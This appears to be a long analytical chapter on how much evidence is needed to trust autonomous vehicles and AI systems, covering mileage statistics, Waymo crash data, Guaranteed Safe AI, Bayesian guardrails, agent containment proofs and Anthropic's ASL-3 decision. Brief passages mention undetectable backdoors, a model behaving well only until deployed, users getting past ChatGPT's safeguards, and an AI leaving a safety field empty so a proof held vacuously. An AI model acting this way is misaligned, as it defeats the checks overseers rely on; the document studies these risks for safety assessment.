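As with the 299-trial gate, a car with half the permitted failure rate usually doesn't pass this test. A car with a tenth of the human death rate has only a 74% chance of passing. A test that allows one death requires 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

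Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini had made a more general argument in 1993. If testers start by treating every failure rate as equally plausible and then see no failures in $t_0$ hours, the probability that the system survives another $t$ hours is $t_0/(t_0+t)$. A thousand failure-free hours therefore give only a 50% chance of surviving a thousand more. A common target in aviation is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340 years with a thousand aircraft always in the air. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) restates their conclusion that failure-free testing alone can't support claims of such low failure rates.

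These calculations also assume that the system and its use stay the same, as Strigini pointed out in a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). Developers keep updating the software in driverless cars, and strictly speaking each update restarts the count of miles. The miles are also not fully independent, since every car in a fleet may run the same program. In April 2026, Apollo Go's robotaxis stopped across Wuhan, China, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed.

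### A formal rule for keeping a safe distance

One response is to prove that a car follows safe driving rules, which needs no mileage at all. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the company Mobileye proposed such rules in 2017 under the name *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS). If a car travels at speed $v_r$ behind another with speed $v_f$, the smallest safe gap is

$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}},$$

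or zero if the result is negative. The formula covers a worst case in which the car ahead brakes as hard as it can, at $b_{\max}$. The rear car keeps accelerating at $a$ during its response time $\rho$, then brakes at only $b_{\min}$. The first three terms are the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car travels while stopping.

Suppose both cars are moving at 20 metres per second (45 miles per hour), the response time is half a second, $a$ is 2 metres per second squared, $b_{\min}$ is 4 and $b_{\max}$ is 8. The safe gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. A car that keeps this gap and brakes as required can't hit the one in front.

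The guarantee depends on the assumed limits. If the car ahead can brake at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the gap is five metres too short and the rear car could hit the car ahead at 14 miles per hour. If the car ahead hits a wall and stops dead, the safe gap is 65 metres. A developer could make the car always keep a 65-metre gap, but other drivers would keep pulling into it.

The rule also depends on accurate measurements. If the sensors overestimate the front car's speed by 2 metres per second, the computed gap is again five metres too short, and if they miss the car altogether, the system doesn't apply the rule to it. Using two kinds of sensor helps, but fog or glare can make both fail at once. RSS therefore moves much of the uncertainty from driving decisions to perception, for which it has no comparable proof.

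RSS also has rules for sideways distance, right of way and blocked views. Together, its rules are meant to ensure that a car never *causes* a crash, though it can still be in one that someone else causes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and in which someone was hurt or an airbag deployed. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In another, a Waymo stopped in a freeway lane where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got around it safely, but a fifth hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. A stationary car easily satisfies the following-distance rule, but this one still helped cause the crash.

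### Adding what engineers already believe

Another response is to combine the road test with knowledge from before it began. An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a *prior*, a probability for every possible death rate, which few people could justify. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses *conservative Bayesian inference*, which requires only a partial belief. Of the priors that fit this belief, the method uses the one that gives the lowest final confidence in the car.

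In a simple version, engineers state a probability $\theta$ that the car's death rate is at most $\varepsilon$, and the assessor wants to know whether the rate is at most the human rate $p$. After $n$ miles without a death, the most pessimistic prior puts probability $\theta$ at exactly $\varepsilon$, the worst rate the belief allows. It puts the rest just above $p$, because a barely unacceptable car is the hardest to expose. The assessor's confidence is then

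$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

The table shows how many miles without a death are needed for 95% confidence that the car is no deadlier than human drivers, if $\varepsilon$ is a tenth of the human rate.

| Engineers' prior confidence that the car is ten times as safe | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
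| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | None |

The required distance is far below 275 million miles with a strong prior belief and higher with a weak one. After a death, the most pessimistic prior assigns the engineers' 90% probability to a death rate of exactly zero. The death rules out that rate, so confidence falls to zero however far the car drives. To avoid this, the engineers must also state the lowest death rate they find believable. If they choose a hundredth of the human rate, one death raises the required distance from 76 million to 496 million miles, more than the 435 million of the ordinary test.

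The method is guaranteed to be conservative only if the engineers' stated beliefs are well calibrated. If engineers who say "90%" are right just 60% of the time, confidence after 76 million clean miles could be as low as 76%. There are too few finished driverless cars to check whether the engineers are well calibrated.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

The third response is to deploy some cars and compare their crashes with those of human drivers. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so comparing injuries takes much less driving. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table gives Waymo's published reductions in crashes relative to human drivers, with crash counts calculated from them. The exact intervals are based on those counts and treat the human rate as known.

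| Crashes with | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Waymo reported similar reductions of 92%, 83% and 82% over the roughly 170 million miles driven by the end of 2025. It uses exact intervals, including Clopper-Pearson's. The choice of interval hardly matters, since even with three crashes the counterpart of Wilson's interval would give 85% to 98%.

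The choice of human benchmark matters much more. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), uses 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the busier areas where its cars drive and adds an estimate of injury crashes not reported to the police. The IIHS study uses police reports from the whole urban area.

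Teoh and colleagues read the reports of 736 crashes involving highly automated vehicles and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported, so that they could compare the vehicles with human drivers. They found 64 such crashes in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than human drivers' (95% interval 60% to 75%). The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower (68% to 89%). The result for all crashes varied by city, from 76% lower in Phoenix to 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, where Waymo had only two crashes.

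An independent study with a much lower human benchmark reached nearly the same figure for injuries. Even in the least favorable comparison, which sets Waymo's full count of injury crashes against the IIHS rate for humans, Waymo's rate is 55% lower. The cars therefore very likely reduce injuries on the streets studied, though the exact percentage is uncertain.

Part of the reduction may come from empty cars. About half of the Waymos in the crashes Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared crashes of several companies' driverless cars with crashes of human-driven cars. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human-driven ones, but the driverless figure rose to 44% when the car was occupied. Empty cars therefore explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and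 crashes that set them off fell by as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence against the view that empty cars explain most of the benefit.

Critics also question the comparison with average drivers, since a robotaxi often replaces a professional driver. A July 2026 report from Hunter College and the group Open Plans put Waymo's rate of crashes with a death or serious injury at 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, rejects this finding and notes that a single crash accounts for a third of the statistical case. If the case depends on three crashes, an exact confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.3 to 4.4, so the data don't show that Waymo is worse. The cities also differ, with human drivers having four times as many serious crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, by Waymo's figures. Ride-hail drivers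 are still a relevant benchmark, as the report argues, but Waymo says no public data is good enough to make the comparison.

Waymo publishes no separate figure for deaths because it has driven too few miles. Its total is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but those miles included fatal crashes. In January 2025, a driver going 98 miles per hour hit a line of stopped cars and killed someone in a car that then bumped an empty Waymo. That September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a turning Waymo, landed in the path of another car and died.

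Other road users struck first in both cases, but the statistics for human drivers also count every vehicle involved, whoever was at fault. Counted this way, human-driven vehicles have about 2.2 involvements in fatal crashes per 100 million miles in the IIHS data. At that rate, Waymo would have had about six. It would have two or fewer by luck about 6% of the time, so the record is encouraging but doesn't show with 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is lower, even if there were no other deaths.

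### What approval rested on

None of this evidence existed when Waymo opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Its cars drove only 74,000 miles there without a human driver that year. If nobody died in those miles, the upper bound on the death rate is about 3,700 times the human rate. Waymo had also driven more than 20 million miles in autonomous mode, nearly all with a person ready to take over. Even if the cars had driven all those miles without that person and nobody had died, the bound would have been 14 times the human rate.

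Waymo says it decides whether to release its software using a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. It sets acceptance criteria for different hazards and tests each new version against them. For example, it compares the software with a model of an alert, sober human driver. In simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These tests are heuristics, and Waymo checks them against its later crash record.

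US regulators have mostly acted after deployment. California issues permits for driverless cars and, since 2014, has required companies testing them to report crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required crash reports since 2021 and oversees recalls. Neither required companies to provide a formal proof of safety or complete 275 million miles of test driving before deployment.

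Waymo's record suggests that its judgement was good, at least about crashes on ordinary streets. But one company's success doesn't show that safety cases are well calibrated. Waymo's main competitor, Cruise, also ran driverless cars in San Francisco. In 2023, another vehicle threw a woman into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but ended up on top of her. The car then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise stopped driverless operations that October. It didn't publish the mileage needed to calculate its crash rate, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that companies still don't have to publish this figure.

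### Failures that crash rates missed

The Cruise car's manoeuvre is normally sensible but was terrible in that situation. A Waymo in Arizona later made the opposite mistake. After running over the foot of a teenager who had climbed out while it was moving, it stayed there for more than eight minutes. Neither "pull over after a crash" nor "stay still after a crash" is right in both cases, and such events are too rare to affect an average crash rate.

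Other failures caused no crashes. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses whose lights were flashing. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

Something similar happened on freeways. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars that could drive past ramp closures into construction zones, as CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. That autumn, its cars entered closed lanes eight times in about five weeks and three more times in one day. Soon afterwards, one car briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock.

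California banned Waymo from its freeways, calling the risk to construction workers an "imminent hazard", and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. In late November it recalled all 4,488 of its cars twice on the same day, once for closed lanes and once for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

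No one could have predicted the freeway problem from the 82% reduction, because Waymo's comparison covers only ordinary streets. This is a plain case of distribution shift. Keeping a safe following distance wouldn't have helped either, since a car can do that while driving into a closed lane. A human supervisor or a passenger could see that something was wrong long before anyone was hurt, so regulators should count such near misses as well as crashes. They should also require evidence that a recall has worked, because a fix is new software that needs its own test.

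### What waiting would cost

If the cars are safer than people, keeping them off the road also causes injuries. Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The rates from Teoh and colleagues imply about 330 fewer. A regulator who had insisted on proof first would have given up that benefit, to the extent that the trips replaced ordinary human driving.

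The harm from a wrong decision depends on how many miles the cars drive. If Waymo's cars had been twice as deadly as human drivers, they would have caused about three extra deaths over 275 million miles. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. If driverless cars took over a tenth of that and halved the death rate, each year of delay would mean about 1,700 more deaths. If they doubled the rate instead, each year of use would mean about 3,500 more. It therefore makes sense to start with a small fleet on limited evidence and demand stronger evidence before each large expansion.

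Waymo cites a RAND study that found deploying cars only slightly safer than people would prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones. This is a reason not to wait for perfection, but it applies only if the cars are already slightly safer, which a regulator has to judge. In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), RAND also warned that a backlash after an early crash could halt the industry. Uber and Cruise each shut down driverless programs after a single notorious crash, so wrongly approving a car can also delay the benefits.

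### Proving a limit on average risk

He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, propose a middle course between proof and testing. They consider it impractical to prove that a car is safe in every situation, and they warn that simulations can badly underestimate risk. They would instead prove that the average risk is below a threshold $\theta$:

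$$E_{x\sim P}[f(x)] < \theta.$$

Here $x$ is a driving scenario, $P$ describes how often each scenario occurs in use, and $f(x)$ is 1 if the car fails and 0 if it doesn't. The car may fail in some rare scenarios as long as the total risk stays low enough. Developers would then improve the car, prove a smaller upper limit on the risk, and repeat.

This targets the quantity that matters for road deaths and, unlike a proof about every scenario, allows statistical sampling. But $P$ is hard to know. Suppose developers prove in a simulator that a car causes at most one death per 100 million miles, but the simulator leaves out a situation that occurs once in a million miles and kills someone one time in ten. The true rate could be eleven deaths per 100 million miles. A valid proof would need a limit on how often cars meet situations missing from the simulator, and the freeway closures show how easily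 developers can underestimate this frequency. He and colleagues offer a research plan rather than a finished proof for any car.

Testing of this kind can already identify very unsafe cars. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track. The system showed only 6 of 14 basic driving skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers. At that rate, a 1,000-mile test would have a 95% chance of at least one crash.

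## The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

Some researchers want to prove a limit on the average risk of machines such as driverless cars. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) has the same aim for AI systems in general, including future ones more capable than people. It argues that developers of dangerous AI systems should have to show a quantitative limit on the harm those systems may do, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants already must.

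The design has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then tries to prove that the system meets the specification in the world model, or that its probability of violating the specification is at most some stated value. For a power grid, the world model might predict the load on each line, and the specification might forbid overloads. The verifier would approve an AI's plan for rerouting power only if it could prove that the chance of an overload was below, say, one in a million.

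The AI that wrote the plan can remain a black box, because the verifier can check the plan instead of the network. This is useful because even very small versions of the networks behind language models are still hard to verify.

### The case against relying on tests

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that testing can reveal failures, but argue that finding none proves little. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A malicious developer could plant a backdoor that is practically impossible to detect without knowing the trigger. Tests are also vulnerable to distribution shift, which powerful AI may cause by changing the world it operates in.

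The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal compares AI to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for understanding how a system works, but it is weaker support for formal proof, because engineers made bridges safer with approximate models and safety margins.

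An example in "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" shows how easy it is to overstate what a test proves. The paper says that if a car drives a million miles without a safety driver intervening, its failure rate is "probably" below one per million miles. But a car with exactly that failure rate has a 37% chance of passing the test, so the confidence is only 63%. By the rule of three, 95% confidence requires three million miles without an intervention.

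### How strong is the guarantee?

Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible verifiers by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | What supports the claim that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing quantitative |
| 1 to 2 | Informal tests, then a standard set of tests |
| 3 to 5 | Randomised tests, then automated attacks, then attacks that also use the system's internal states |
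| 6 to 7 | A search that would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
| 8 | A search with a known limit on how much it has left uncovered so far |
| 9 | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Under the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, strong guarantees require level 8 or higher. A search at level 6 or 7 will eventually give the right answer, but it gives no bound on its error when a decision is due, so it is still a heuristic.

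World models have a similar scale, from 0 to 5. A black-box simulator is at level 1, a causal model that experts have fully audited is at level 3, and a model proved consistent with the laws of physics is at level 4. Level 5 needs no model, because the specification holds in every possible world. The scale for specifications runs from 0 to 7. Hand-written rules for a few limited properties are at level 3, and level 7 would cover everything people might want in every situation.

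A high level in one part can't make up for a low level in another. A level 9 proof about a level 1 simulator bounds the system's failure rate in the simulator, which may be very different from its failure rate in use.

### An example: translating a program

One of the paper's examples is using a language model to translate software from C to Rust. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to be free of certain kinds of security flaws. The world model describes which inputs the program can receive and what an attacker can do.

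Suppose the program adds two whole numbers, and the world model says that each is between zero and a billion.

1. The language model writes a Rust version.
2. The verifier tries to prove that both versions give the same sum for every permitted pair of numbers.
3. If it finds a proof, the developer can use the new version. If not, the language model tries again or the developer keeps the old one.

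The proof covers all of the roughly $10^{18}$ permitted pairs, which would take more than 30 years to test at a billion per second. It doesn't cover pairs outside the world model. For example, if a user enters one billion and two billion, the sum is too large for a standard 32-bit integer, and the two versions may behave differently. And if the original program adds the numbers when it should multiply them, the proof guarantees that the Rust version does the same.

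This is one of the easier examples because everything happens inside a computer. Another example is a medical diagnosis system, whose world model would have to describe the human body and the environmental causes of disease.

### Does the proof only move the uncertainty?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal only moves the problem "around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches the world, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort asking directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson makes the same objection in the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Dickson notes that the guarantee for the Perseverance Mars lander covered its onboard software, but not the physical landing or a short circuit in the computer.

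*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but argues that the model only has to be conservative. For example, a model can correctly put an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting its exact value. If the model allows for everything that can happen in reality, any plan that is safe in the model is also safe in reality. Such a model is a guaranteed-conservative method, since it can cause false refusals but not false approvals.

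This is correct, but someone must still show that the model allows for everything that can happen. The reply's example of a useful simplified model is the simulator Google DeepMind used to train a table-tennis robot. The simulator represented the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. The robot could beat most people, but no one had proven a limit on the simulator's error, so the evidence for the simulator was the kind that supports a calibrated heuristic. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes formally guaranteed world models among its goals and says they "remain challenging to construct".

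Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a way to allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a plan proved safe for $n$ steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

With $\epsilon$ = 0.1%, this is 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. To keep the risk below one in a million over 1,000 steps, $\epsilon$ would have to be about one in a billion. If the only evidence for the model is that its predictions have been right so far, the rule of three requires about three billion independent steps without an error, which is as much testing as the proof was supposed to replace. The model needs less testing if it relies on well-established physics, or if most of its errors are harmless.

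*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of the research, concludes that predictive accuracy alone doesn't show that a world model is safe, because errors in the model's observations or memory can lead to unsafe decisions.

The reply's best answer is to monitor the system in use. If observations differ from the model's predictions, a simpler backup controller takes over. The verifier then only has to prove that the backup could still bring the system to safety a few steps from now. This could prevent many model errors from causing harm, but it requires a monitor that detects them in time and a backup that is safe. Even stopping, the obvious backup for a car, can be unsafe, as it was for the Waymo that stopped in a freeway lane.

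Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans that threaten humanity, accurate world models must be possible. But people might not be able to audit those models. The AI also needs to predict only that one plan will work, while the verifier needs a model that covers every way a plan could cause harm. They argue more convincingly that every safety method relies on assumptions and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Explicit assumptions can still be false, but a regulator can challenge them.

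The two sides are far apart on DNA synthesis. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of Dalrymple's co-authors, had proposed machines that make DNA only after proving it safe. Hatfield-Dodds says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The reply proposes a simpler and more cautious test, which would refuse any sequence whose proteins might help a virus enter a human cell. It acknowledges that the test would also block some useful gene therapies and is too hard for current methods. The test covers only part of Dalrymple and colleagues' specification for the same problem, which also includes toxic chemicals and other harmful substances.

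Dickson's claim that advocates promise failure rates of 0% is easier to answer. According to the reply, advocates seek limits on the probability of failure, such as a guarantee that a component has at most a 1% chance of getting too hot. The 2024 paper's definition explicitly allows such limits.

### A guardrail that trusts the most pessimistic theory

Someone who is unsure which world model is right can use many and act on the most pessimistic plausible one. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can give a valid limit on the probability of harm. The method assigns a prior probability to each theory in a list of theories about the world, then updates the probabilities as data comes in.

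| Theory | Probability that the theory is true | Chance of harm if it is |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% |
| B | 9% | 5% |
| C | 1% | 80% |

A plain estimate averages the theories' chances of harm, weighted by each theory's probability, which gives about 2%. The conservative bound is the highest chance of harm under any plausible theory. A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all the likelier theories. With $\alpha$ = 5%, only A and B are plausible, and the bound is 5%. With $\alpha$ = 0.5%, C is plausible too, and the bound rises to 80%. A guardrail with a 10% limit would block the action only with the smaller $\alpha$. Blocking it would be right if C is true and a false refusal otherwise.

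The bound holds at every step with probability $1-\delta$ only if $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true theory, so the true theory must be on the list.

Bengio and colleagues tested the bound in a simple game, where an agent chose among ten actions up to 25 times. The rewards depended on a hidden code of ten zeros and ones, so there were 1,024 theories. Any reward above a certain size caused an explosion, which ended the game and counted as a death. A guardrail blocked every action whose estimated chance of causing an explosion was above a limit, and the game also ended if it blocked all ten. The table gives the average results over 10,000 games.

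| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward | Actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | None with a strict limit, frequent with a loose one | Generally lower than with the true theory when the limit is loose | Fewer than the conservative bound with $\alpha$ near 0 |
| Conservative bound, $\alpha$ near 0 | Few | Low | Almost all |
| Conservative bound, medium $\alpha$ | Similar to the plain average, sometimes more and sometimes fewer | Similar to the plain average | Between the two extremes |
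| Conservative bound, $\alpha$ near 1 | Frequent | Higher, until early deaths reduce it | Few |
| Uses the true theory | Almost none with a strict limit, many with a 10% limit | Generally higher than the plain average when the limit is loose | Only those whose true risk exceeds the limit |

Only very small values of $\alpha$ give a useful guarantee. Each code had a prior probability of 1 in 1,024, so 95% confidence requires an $\alpha$ below 0.005%, and any value above about 0.1% guarantees nothing. The guaranteed version was therefore safe mainly because it blocked almost everything, and the medium settings had no clear advantage over the plain average. A realistic list would contain far more theories, most with much smaller prior probabilities, so it would need an even smaller $\alpha$.

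The bound could also fail on the most dangerous actions. When an action had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, the bound with a large $\alpha$ usually underestimated that risk. The same setting often overestimated the risk of safer actions, so its record over all actions made the bound look more reliable than it was.

Even the guardrail that used the true theory allowed many deaths under a 10% limit on risk per action, because 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk have a combined risk of 93%. Keeping the risk below 5% per game would require a limit of about 0.2% per action.

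Bengio and colleagues list over-caution as an open problem. *Learning When Not to Learn* makes some progress on a simpler problem, in which a learner can act or abstain. If its inputs are independent draws from one distribution, a cautious algorithm provably loses less and less reward per decision.

### What cheap proofs change

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that strong guarantees of even fairly simple software properties took highly specialised labour. They hoped AI would do most of this work. The reply to the critics reported that AI's success rate on a set of formal mathematics problems had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. AI systems now routinely find hard proofs, so this part of the proposal looks much more realistic.

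Dickson had expected AI to help with proofs, but argued that many of the greatest difficulties come earlier, in building the model and writing the specification. That objection still holds, because a proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true or that the conclusion is what people wanted.

Translating a requirement into formal language is error-prone. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which only 25% to 34% of language models' translations into a planning language kept the original meaning. The test used models from around 2024, so current ones probably do better. But a verifier can't detect this kind of error, because a mistranslated requirement can still have a valid proof.

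The reply suggests that AI could also help people write specifications by finding surprising consequences and counterexamples. This should catch many mistakes, but it is a form of testing, and finding no counterexample doesn't prove that the specification is right. The guarantee would then depend on a heuristic for its most important part, the specification. The reply also accepts that the approach is unsuitable for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety.

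Hatfield-Dodds's objection that large networks are too complex to verify matters less if the verifier checks only their outputs. But making proofs easier to produce does little to answer the objection that the world model may be wrong.

### ARIA's change of plan

Dalrymple tried to put the proposal into practice at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, began in mid-2024 and runs until the end of 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build support for a rule requiring powerful AI to act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

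One strand of the programme was to spend £18 million on specialised AI systems that could use its modelling and proof tools. ARIA cancelled it in November 2025, shortly before applications closed, and put the money into the tools instead. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be chosen.

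Nora Ammann now directs the programme. Her new programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), gives another reason for the change: timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA now puts more weight on making society resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

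Verified software has a good record in this field. In an earlier US defence programme called HACMS, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Building these components took a lot of human work, which AI could now reduce.

ARIA still wants to model physical systems such as energy networks and medical devices, and says its belief in the vision hasn't changed. But it has chosen to start with software, where the world-model objection is weakest because the program can be described exactly. This change of plan doesn't show that the original proposal was wrong. Ammann writes that as AI does more of the proving, trust comes to depend on "the specs and surrounding assumptions", so the programme is funding better ways for people to check them. Dickson takes a similar view of where the difficulty lies.

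### Proving what an agent's software will allow

An AI agent acts through ordinary software that turns a model's output into actions, such as opening a file. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove limits on this software's actions without assuming anything about how the model behaves.

They verified the central loop of PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. The model can request any of four types of action, with any details and in any order. The proof shows that, whatever the model requests, the software reads files only inside a chosen folder, uses only tools on an approved list, and stops after a set number of steps. A team of Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny, an automatic proof checker, verified each part in 2.5 seconds or less.

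A model that recognises a test can pass the 299-trial gate by behaving well until it is deployed, but it can't defeat this guarantee, whose proof covers every action the model could request. The guarantee also remains valid if the developer replaces the model with a more capable one.

The guarantee holds only if every action goes through the verified software. A bug in the operating system, or another route to the internet, could let the agent bypass that software, so Moon and Varshney recommend isolating the agent as well. The guarantee is also only as strict as the list of permitted actions. If the list includes a tool that runs any command, the proof rules out very little. An agent allowed to send email could still send a fraudulent one, because the proof doesn't cover the meaning of what the agent writes. In a safety case for a released model, such a proof could show that certain actions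 are impossible, but the developer would need other evidence about the permitted ones.

Blocking bad actions doesn't ensure that the agent does its job either. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents that carry out transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for most of their main findings as very uncertain.

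Moon and Varshney also describe a valid proof that gives no protection. Their system checked each specification automatically, for instance by planting an error and confirming that the proof then failed. For one agent, the template for the safety rules had no field matching the agent's main actions. When the AI writing the specification could see the agent's code, it left the corresponding field empty. The safety rule was then true only because it applied to nothing, just as "every recorded tool call is on the approved list" is true if the software never records a tool call. The specification passed every check, and Dafny accepted the proof. Moon and Varshney propose another check that each safety rule applies to something the agent can do.

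## Releasing frontier models when danger cannot be ruled out

A containment proof can limit the actions an agent's software carries out, but not what a chatbot explains to someone who wants to build a weapon. The companies that develop frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, have no proof that covers such explanations, so they use tests, which often give unclear results. In 2025, when tests couldn't rule out that a model had a dangerous capability, Anthropic and OpenAI both acted as if it did.

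### Ruling a capability out

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds, each with its own protections. One threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reaches it needs AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. When Anthropic announced its first ASL-3 release, it said that a model also needs these protections if Anthropic hasn't yet shown that the model is "sufficiently far below" the threshold.

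In the system card for Claude Opus 4, the test report released with the model, Anthropic distinguishes *rule-out* tests from harder *rule-in* tests. Anthropic can be confident that a model lacks a capability if it does badly on a rule-out test, and that it has the capability if it does well on a rule-in test. For two long virology tasks, a score below 50% rules the capability out and a score above 80% rules it in. A score in between calls for more evaluation.

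Like the 299-trial gate, this gate requires the developer to show that the system is safe. But a model that fails this one still reaches users, with extra safeguards, so a false alarm does much less harm than wrongly withholding the model would. Suppose releasing a dangerous model without safeguards is 1,000 times as bad as adding safeguards to a harmless one. If the safeguards work, adding them is worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 0.1%.

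### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025 without determining that the model needed it. The most informative evidence came from a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. Outside experts graded the plans.

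| Group | Average score | Ratio to the internet-only group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more a significant additional risk. Opus 4's estimated ratio was 2.53, so a rule that used only the estimate would have cleared it. Anthropic decided that this was too close to 2.8 to rule out the danger.

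A confidence bound supports that decision. If the ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, a rough 95% upper bound on the ratio is 3.6 for Opus 4 and 2.4 for Sonnet 4. A rule requiring the bound to be below 2.8 would have cleared only Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released under the lower ASL-2 standard. If the figures are instead 95% margins of error, the rule would have cleared neither model. To clear Opus 4 with the same averages and spread, Anthropic would have needed about 80 people per group.

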